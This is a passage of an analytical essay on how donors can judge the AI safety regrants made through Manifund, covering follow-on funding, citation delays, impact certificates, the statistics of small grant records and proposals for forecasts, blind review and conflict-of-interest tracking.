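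The later funding is some evidence that Hubinger was not simply doing a former student a favor. Coefficient Giving's decision in 2026 is stronger evidence than SFF's in 2023, because it came after three years of published research and nothing suggests that it depended on these ties. Still, people in AI safety often move between receiving grants and making them. Manifund now lists Hoogland among the people it would like as regrantors, so he may soon be giving money to people who know his own funders.

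### What follow-on funding misses

Large funders may refuse a project for reasons unrelated to its quality. Adam Gleave told Richardson that SaferAI, which he had funded, could not take money from Open Philanthropy. Regrantors who support such groups will tend to see less follow-on funding for their grantees, even though these groups may need regrantors most. Regrantors who look for neglected projects may also treat later funding as a reason to stop giving. After SFF made a grant to Timaeus, Abramovitch wrote that he would not give it more Manifund money for the time being.

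Later funders may also be paying for something different from what the regrantor funded. In 2023 Austin Chen gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which was then a game about AI safety. It later became a set of tools for studying AI models, and Manifund cites the donations it has attracted since. Chen may have been right about the founder, but later donors weren't paying for the game. Manifund also estimates a tenfold return on its grants to Apollo Research, based on roughly $20 million that it thinks Apollo's company raised in 2026. Investors in a company usually hope for a profit, so they decide partly on the sales they expect.

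Evaluators can sometimes look at the work instead. The 2023 proposal included a promise to find out within six months whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. Richardson thought it had proved worth pursuing and pointed to several papers, though he said he had low confidence in his opinions and was not well placed to judge the research.

Timaeus' *Final update and close-out* (2026) gives a less flattering account of its second project on Manifund, the one Gleave supported in 2024. The team had planned four pieces of research. It never published the main project from the first, although some of the ideas went into a later paper. It did not build the planned detector for hidden behavior in AI models, and someone else completed a similar project. The third piece led to a position paper and ongoing research. The team did not attempt the fourth. These results are respectable,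 since Timaeus had asked for $670,000 and received $80,680, but they are mixed. Judging by follow-on funding would make the second grant look like another big success, because the same $160 million came after it.

### Late recognition of new ideas

Judging grants by later opinion disadvantages original research most, because such research tends to be slow to win recognition. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied research articles published in 2001 across all scientific fields. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and as more novel if those journals were far apart in subject. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1% in the long run, but less likely in the first few years. They were also cited more in other fields than in their own. A panel of AI safety specialists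 deciding after four months could easily miss such work.

*Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara, Radicchi and colleagues, 2015) examines much longer delays, using about 22 million papers from more than a century. It measures how long each paper went largely unnoticed before its citations rose. It finds no clear line between "sleeping beauties" and ordinary papers, which suggests that late recognition is a matter of degree and not a rare accident. One of its sleeping beauties is the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics, which drew most of its attention decades later.

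Both studies counted citations by scientists, and funders may notice good work sooner or later than scientists do. Many uncited papers deserve to be ignored, so a regrantor can't defend every unpopular grant as ahead of its time. Donors who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years may reasonably prefer research that other people can use soon. Even so, a low score after one round is weak evidence against an original project. Follow-on funding can identify grants like the one to Timaeus, which SFF also supported within months, but not a 2023 grant whose value nobody has noticed yet.

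### Paying for results afterwards

Impact certificates are meant to reward early donors once a project's results are known. An investor funds a project early and receives a certificate for a share of the credit. If the project goes well, a donor who wants to reward good results buys the certificate, and the investor can use the money to fund something else. Manifund imagines that its regrantors could have sold such certificates when Timaeus joined Resolution and spent the proceeds on new projects.

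Manifund tried this on a small scale in 2024, when it ran a market for projects that had applied to ACX Grants, the blogger Scott Alexander's grant program. According to Manifund (2024), Alexander funded 33 projects directly for $1.35 million, and the other applicants could offer certificates to investors. Investors paid about $50,000 for shares in 12 projects with a combined valuation of about $200,000, so they bought roughly a quarter of the credit for those projects.

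The final buyers still have to decide what a success is worth. Weinberg said the organizers of one such market asked buyers to value finished projects as they would proposals, adjusting for the chance of success. On one reading of this rule, a project that deserved a $10,000 grant when it had a one-in-four chance of working would sell for $40,000 if it worked and nothing if it failed.

Certificates solve the problem of timing if buyers are willing to wait. Someone buying a share of Timaeus's work in 2033 could check whether researchers still used its methods, while an impact future would have settled ten years earlier. But investors must still predict what a buyer will like, just as Speculators predict Recommenders' opinions. The buyer could be a friend of the grantee or impressed by the same early endorsements. Waiting helps most when the results are easy to see. Anyone can check whether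 researchers use the WMDP benchmark, but it may never be clear whether private advice to a government prevented a disaster.

Waiting also makes the reward less certain. An investor who bought certificates in 2022 expecting to sell them to the FTX Future Fund would have lost that buyer within months. A certificate's value can't fall below zero, so investors lose only their stake if a project does serious harm, but could make many times their money if it succeeds. A host would therefore still have to screen out dangerous projects.

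A simpler proposal is for large funders to pay back small ones. A commenter on Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* gave an example in which an organization receives $50,000 from a small funder and later $500,000 from Coefficient Giving, and $50,000 of the later grant goes back to the small funder. Small funders would then have a reason to support projects that Coefficient Giving was likely to fund anyway, and those projects could start sooner. Another commenter believed that Lightcone Commons would do something similar by repaying its direct grantors without increasing their budgets.

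Repaying only the original sum gives regrantors little reason to back long shots. If one grant in five attracts a larger funder, the regrantor gets back a fifth of the money, however good that one grant turns out to be. The rule would also need to define which later grants count. Joel Becker might have received nothing for the $7,200 he gave Rob Long, because the $2 million that followed went to Eleos AI, which didn't exist when he made the grant.

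## How much a record of a few grants can show

Even if a donor could wait until everyone agreed which grants had been hits, they would have to separate a regrantor's skill from luck. Hits are rare and most regrantors make only a few grants a year, so one lucky grant can make an ordinary record look excellent.

### Ten grants in an invented example

As a made-up example, suppose that 2% of an average regrantor's grants succeed, compared with 4% of a skilled regrantor's. Each makes ten grants, and each grant succeeds or fails independently of the others.

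Each of the average regrantor's grants has a 2% chance of being a hit, so the chance of at least one hit in ten grants is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. For the skilled regrantor, whose grants each have a 4% chance, it is about 34%.

Now take 200 regrantors, half of them skilled. After ten grants each, about 34 of the skilled regrantors and 18 of the average ones will have had a hit. If a donor knows only that a regrantor has had one, the chance that this person is skilled is 34 / (34 + 18), or about 65%. The donor would have said 50% before seeing any results. The same method gives the other rows of this table:

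| Record after ten grants | Average regrantor | Skilled regrantor | Chance that the regrantor is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hits | 82% | 66% | 45% |
| At least one hit | 18% | 34% | 65% |
| At least two hits | 1.6% | 5.8% | 78% |

A hit means even less if skill is rare. If only one regrantor in ten is skilled, a hit raises the chance that a regrantor is skilled from 10% to about 17%.

A donor who wants firmer evidence might accept a 5% risk of calling an average regrantor skilled and want an 80% chance of recognizing a skilled one. These are common standards in statistics. The number of grants needed is roughly:

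n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

The figures 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much luck affects a single grant, and the denominator is the difference the donor is trying to detect. Over 390 grants, an average regrantor would expect about 8 hits and a skilled one about 16, and the donor would judge a regrantor skilled if they had 13 or more.

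This calculation assumes that the donor knows the average rate is 2%. Comparing two regrantors would take about 900 grants each, because luck affects both records. Manifund's regrantors averaged ten or eleven grants each in the 2025 cycle. At 11 grants a year, a regrantor would need 35 years to make 390, and all of Manifund's regrantors together had made only 331 by mid-2026.

Donors also tend to hear about whichever regrantor did best. If 13 average regrantors make ten grants each, and each grant has a 2% chance of being a hit, the chance of at least one hit among the 130 grants is 1 − 0.98¹³⁰, or 93%. Manifund advises donors to consider who has made the best returns on their grants when deciding where to give. In this example, donors who followed that advice would nearly always find someone to reward for luck rather than skill.

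Regrantors who make more grants have more chances of a hit. Manifund's dashboard lists 38 grants by Ryan Kidd in the 2025 cycle and two by Alexandra Bates. An average regrantor with 38 grants would have a 54% chance of at least one hit, while a skilled regrantor with two would have an 8% chance. Judging regrantors only by their number of hits would therefore favor those who make many small grants.

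If the best regrantors are much better than average, a record can show more than the example suggests. Someone with a hit rate of 10% would stand out after roughly 40 grants. But other factors make records less informative. Regrantors often fund the same project, so their successes are not independent, and one good outcome for Timaeus now appears in four people's records. Hits also differ greatly in size, so a single grant could determine which of two portfolios has the higher total value.

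### What venture capital records show

Venture capital firms face a similar problem, since a few investments produce most of their profits, but they have longer records and an agreed measure of success. *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance* (Korteweg and Sørensen, 2017) found that some private equity firms, which include venture capital firms, really are better than others. The top quarter could expect to earn their investors 7 to 8 percentage points a year more than the bottom quarter.

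Those firms are hard to identify. A venture capital firm whose first five funds performed in the top quarter had only a 37% chance of being in the top quarter for expected future returns, against 25% for a firm chosen at random. Investors would need to see 25 or more funds from each firm to identify the best ones with reasonable certainty, and about 95% of venture capital firms had managed five or fewer. Korteweg and Sørensen concluded that investors need other information, such as how a firm is organized and how it finds deals.

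Early success can also lead to later success without any skill at choosing. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020) studied individual investments by venture capital firms. (This is Ramana Nanda, not the regrantor Neel Nanda.) For each additional stock market listing among a firm's first ten investments, the share of its later investments that went public was about 1.6 percentage points higher, from a base of under 20%. Around half of this advantage came from when, where and in which industries the firms invested, and the firms showed no consistent ability to pick those markets. The rest seemed to come mainly from access, because founders and other investors wanted to work with firms that had already done well.

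A regrantor who funds a famous project may afterwards hear from more promising founders and receive a larger budget. A regrantor whose first success was luck could therefore have more successes later, which would make the first look like good judgment.

Access to good projects is worth less to a donor than to an investor. Start-ups sell a limited number of shares, so an investor with good access can make profits that others can't, whereas a nonprofit can usually take money from everyone. If a well-known regrantor attracts good projects and funds one that three other funders would have supported, the donor gains little. The donor gains more if founders with no other funder approach that regrantor first.

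### Manifund's reviews of its own grants

Manifund has published two reviews of its past AI safety regrants. Jesse Richardson, who had recently joined its staff, wrote one in 2025 that covered three grants he admired and three he thought were poor fits for regranting. He called his opinions "low-confidence, hot takes". The other review is part of Manifund's appeal for 2026 funding.

Richardson was willing to criticize named regrantors, including people Manifund might want back. The three projects he admired had received about $189,000 from regrantors, and the three he considered poor fits had received $550,000. He also reported that one of his favorites, a $9,000 grant toward a 2024 review of AI safety research, led to a post that got about half as many reader votes as the previous year's. Neel Nanda, who had helped fund the review, thought less of the grant than Richardson did.

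However, none of the three poor fits was a known failure. AI Frontiers, the publication that Dan Hendrycks had funded, was only two weeks old. Hendrycks objected that his grant for the WMDP benchmark would have been a fairer example, because people had had more time to judge it. Austin Chen said he wasn't calling the three grants bad, but observed that they were large, went to established organizations and each came from one very busy regrantor. Those are sensible reasons to doubt that regranting added much, but they are little help in judging whether the regrantors had chosen good projects.

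Richardson also raised the possibility that a grant might do harm, which a list of successes leaves out. Leopold Aschenbrenner had given $200,000 to Epoch AI for a new test of AI models, and Richardson worried that such tests help companies build more powerful systems. He couldn't settle the question because the proposal was confidential.

In its 2026 appeal, Manifund writes that "a few successes can prove the value of our program". The appeal describes six successes, covering seven projects that received about $741,000 from regrantors. The dashboard lists 201 projects and $5.1 million, so donors can't learn from the appeal how the other 194 projects, which received about 85% of the money, turned out. The dashboard gives amounts and reasons for these grants but no results, and the appeal doesn't name any failures.

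Many of the missing projects are too recent to judge. But regrantors had made 185 grants before the 2025 cycle began, and Manifund could have reported on all of them.

Manifund's argument is partly right. If one grant did more good than the whole program cost, and no other grant did serious harm, then the program was worth its cost even if every other grant failed. A donor could reach that conclusion without a list of failures, but would need a believable estimate of the successful grant's value. Manifund's valuation of Timaeus depends on treating a later grant like the sale of a company.

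Donors also can't tell from a past success what to expect next. Someone who gives in 2026 is paying for new grants, often made by new regrantors. To estimate how often those grants will succeed, the donor needs to know how many earlier grants succeeded and how many did not. The donor would also want to know whether another fund could have done better with the same money.

Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch each helped fund three of the six successes, which is better evidence of skill than funding one. But they had two of those projects in common, Timaeus and Apollo Research, and Manifund chose the list of successes after seeing the results.

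To make that list, a Manifund staff member asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to go through the program's grants and rank the best in retrospect. Manifund thought Claude did a good job and used the grants it ranked first to fifth and eighth. Manifund didn't explain why it left out the sixth and seventh.

A model can read about hundreds of grants in an afternoon and has no personal ties to the grantees. But if it relies on public information, it will tend to favor projects with a large online presence, and it may repeat praise that Manifund or the grantees wrote themselves. Asking only for the best grants also guarantees a list of successes. Manifund could have asked the same model to compare every grant's results with its original proposal and to mark those for which it found no evidence either way. A person could then have checked a random sample of its answers.

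### What would have happened anyway

A regrantor deserves credit only for the difference a grant made. Suppose a project turns out to be worth $1 million, in the sense that donors would gladly have paid that much for its results. There was an 80% chance that another funder would have paid for it a few months later, and the delay would have cost a tenth of its value. The regrantor's contribution is then:

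20% × $1,000,000 + 80% × $100,000 = $280,000

If the chance of other funding were only 20%, the contribution would rise to $820,000. The project and its results are the same in both cases, so nobody can work out the regrantor's contribution from the results alone.

Manifund does consider this problem. It describes the Apollo Research grants as less exciting than some others because the organization already had about $2 million, and Richardson had similar doubts about Timaeus. But both judgments came years after the grants, when the organizations' success could easily have made their later funding seem inevitable.

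Before making a grant, regrantors could instead write down how likely they think someone else is to fund the project within six months. Manifund could also follow proposals on its site that no regrantor supported. If most of those projects went ahead with other money, its regrantors would probably be adding less than they think, whereas the grants would matter more if most never started. The comparison would be imperfect because regrantors presumably pass over weaker projects, which would also struggle to raise money elsewhere.

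### Following up every grant

Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, tried to find out what happened to every grant in two rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched briefly online for each grantee at least two years after the grant. He sorted 23 grants by how they had turned out:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
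| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48% (41% by value), did at least as well as Sempere expected. If the six unclear cases all succeeded, the share of grants that met expectations would be 74%. Sempere found that some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

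Sempere didn't have the fund's own expectations to compare with the results, so he had to decide for himself what would count as success. For example, he rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, as more successful than expected because Miles's audience had grown from about 20,000 views per video to 107,000. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether the videos had led anyone to work on AI safety or donate to it.

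Sempere also left out five grants, worth $195,000 or a fifth of the money, because of a perceived conflict of interest. An evaluator who knows the field well enough to judge its grants will often know the grantees too, as a regrantor does. Sempere has since appeared on Manifund's dashboard as a regrantor, with two grants of $50.

Donors can learn more from Sempere's table, even with these gaps, than from a list of six successes, because the table includes the failures and shows how much he couldn't find out. Apart from two examples, he kept his notes on individual grantees private to avoid shaming people who had taken a reasonable risk. A host could also keep such notes private and publish only the totals.

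Outsiders who look only for failures make the opposite mistake to Manifund's. The post *Review of past grants* pointed to $100,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund had given in 2022 for a video game about AI safety. Almost two years later, its writer could find no trace of the game. The grant's main evaluator at the fund agreed that it looked bad in retrospect, but said that most early projects of this kind produce nothing. Both may be right, and one failed game can't show whether the fund's successes made up for its failures.

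Commenters on the same post suggested that a fund spend about 2% of its money on an outside evaluator. For Manifund, that would be $40,000 a year on a $2 million program. They also suggested that a fund label its long shots in advance, so that it couldn't excuse just any failure afterwards as a risk worth taking.

Sempere evaluated 23 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, less than 3% of the more than 820 that EA Funds says the fund made before it closed. Much of the information for a fuller evaluation probably existed, because the fund collected progress reports from grantees every six months. EA Funds warns donors that most grants from the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will return little or nothing. It has promised quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact, and asks people to judge the new fund by those reports.

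No independent evaluation of a full set of AI safety grants appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. Some grantees have reported on their own work, as Timaeus did when it closed its second Manifund project. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, published on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, goes through his program's grantees one at a time.

### Judging decisions before the results are in

Hits are too rare and take too long to reveal much about one regrantor, so a donor might look at evidence that arrives sooner and more often. The earliest is the regrantor's published reasoning. Manifund says it provides more detail per grant than any other AI safety funder.

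A written explanation lets readers check whether a regrantor saw the main risk. When Adam Gleave funded SaferAI, he mentioned his concern that its leaders had little experience for such a fast-growing group. If the group later struggles for that reason, donors will know he had considered the problem and can ask why he went ahead. Joel Becker argued that ChinaTalk was short of money because philanthropists were nervous about China, which anyone could have tested at the time by asking a few of them.

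Reviewers should read these explanations before they learn how the project turned out. Otherwise they are likely to judge the reasons for a grant by whether the project succeeded.

#### Dated forecasts

Forecasts are easier to score than reasons. Open Philanthropy gives its grantmakers an optional form for predicting events connected with a grant, with a probability and a date for each. One grantmaker gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by January 2018. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reported that staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false.

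He used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The grantmakers scored 0.217, only a little better.

Their probabilities were mostly about right on average. Events they considered 70% likely happened roughly 70% of the time. They were much worse at telling in advance which events would happen. Prieto reported that a colleague, Luke Muehlhauser, suspected the grantmakers weren't gathering enough information, since they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. They also seemed overconfident when they were more than 90% sure, since those events happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight such predictions.

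Grantmakers usually scored their own predictions, and 487 predictions that were due had not yet been scored. Prieto warned that people may have chosen easy questions or interpreted unclear results in their own favor. A host could avoid much of this by asking the same questions about every grant and having someone other than the grantmaker score the answers. For example, it could ask whether the grantee will publish the proposal's main piece of work within three months of the planned date.

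Scoring a regrantor's forecasts can reveal poor judgment much faster than counting hits can. Suppose a regrantor makes ten separate forecasts at 90% and only five come true. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time would do that badly about once in 600 tries. A regrantor who makes 11 grants a year and three forecasts per grant would have 33 forecasts to score each year. But a regrantor can forecast well and still choose badly, for example by correctly predicting that a friend's project will achieve very little and funding it anyway.

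#### Delivery of promised work

A host can also check whether grantees did what they said they would. If an average regrantor's grantees deliver 50% of the time and a skilled one's deliver 70% of the time, the host would need about 37 grants to tell the two regrantors apart, compared with 390 when counting hits by the same standards. These rates are invented too, but the host needs fewer grants because delivery is much more common than a hit.

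Whether a grantee delivered what it planned is a poor measure when a good project changes direction. One group in the Astral Codex Ten updates had planned to build statistical software for clinical trials. After the release of GPT-4, it switched to AI safety research, and two of its members later worked on a paper at Anthropic. Neuronpedia similarly moved from a game to research tools. A host should therefore record why a plan changed, and not simply count the change as a failure.

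If the host judged regrantors only on whether their grantees delivered, regrantors would also prefer safe projects with modest goals. Delivery is most useful for spotting a regrantor whose grantees repeatedly produce nothing and can't explain why.

#### Blind review of a random sample

Outside experts could review a random selection of grants without knowing who made them or how they turned out. Evidence from medical research suggests that such reviews are better at finding weak proposals than at ranking good ones.

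An analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants found that those with better review scores tended to have better results. Among applicants with similar backgrounds, a score one standard deviation worse went with about 15% fewer citations. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20%, since the NIH now seldom funds anything lower. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the differences in productivity. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, it would have included 58% of those that ended up in the top half for citations, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

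Reviewers of regrants should therefore answer a simple question, such as whether a reasonable person could have made this grant for the reasons given. If they check 30 randomly chosen grants and none fails this test, the share of all grants that would fail is probably below 10%, because at 10% the chance of finding none would be only about 4%. Two reviewers who each spent two hours per grant at $100 an hour would cost $12,000 in total, well within the 2% that the commenters suggested.

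Full blinding would be difficult in such a small field because reviewers would recognize many projects. Hiding the regrantor's name and the result is easier and still useful. The host could also mix in proposals that no regrantor funded, so that reviewers couldn't assume someone they respect had approved each one.

Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH could choose at random among its best applications, and New Zealand's Health Research Council already did this for one program. A regrantor with two equally promising projects and money for only one could toss a coin and then track both. After enough cases, comparing the funded projects with the unfunded ones would show what the grants had achieved, without anyone having to guess what would have happened otherwise.

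#### Grants with and without conflicts

The same early measures could help show whether conflicts of interest make grants worse. A host would record every tie when the regrantor makes the grant, and later compare delivery, forecasts and blind reviews for grants with and without ties. If grantees without a tie delivered 70% of the time and those with one delivered 50%, about 73 grants of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. No single regrantor makes that many, but Manifund's whole program has made 331.

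At least four of the six successes in Manifund's 2026 appeal involved a known tie. Hubinger had mentored the leaders of both Timaeus and Apollo Research, Becker had shared a home with Rob Long, and Hendrycks sent the WMDP money to his own center. This doesn't show that ties lead to good grants. If most regrants involve ties this strong, most successes will too, even if ties make no difference. Nobody knows the share, because regrantors don't disclose ties consistently. Regrantors named a tie in nine of the 19 explanations counted earlier. At that rate, four or more of six successes would involve ties almost 30% of the time by chance alone.

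The comparison would have to be between similar grants. Regrantors may hear about friends' projects at an earlier stage, when more of them fail, and a $2,000 travel grant is easier to deliver on than a new research group.

Averages can also hide favoritism. Suppose a regrantor funds strangers only if their projects rate at least 7 out of 10, but funds friends whose projects rate at least 5. If several friends' projects rate very highly, the friends' average could still be higher. The host should therefore look at the weakest grants to friends and ask whether the regrantor would have funded a stranger with the same proposal.
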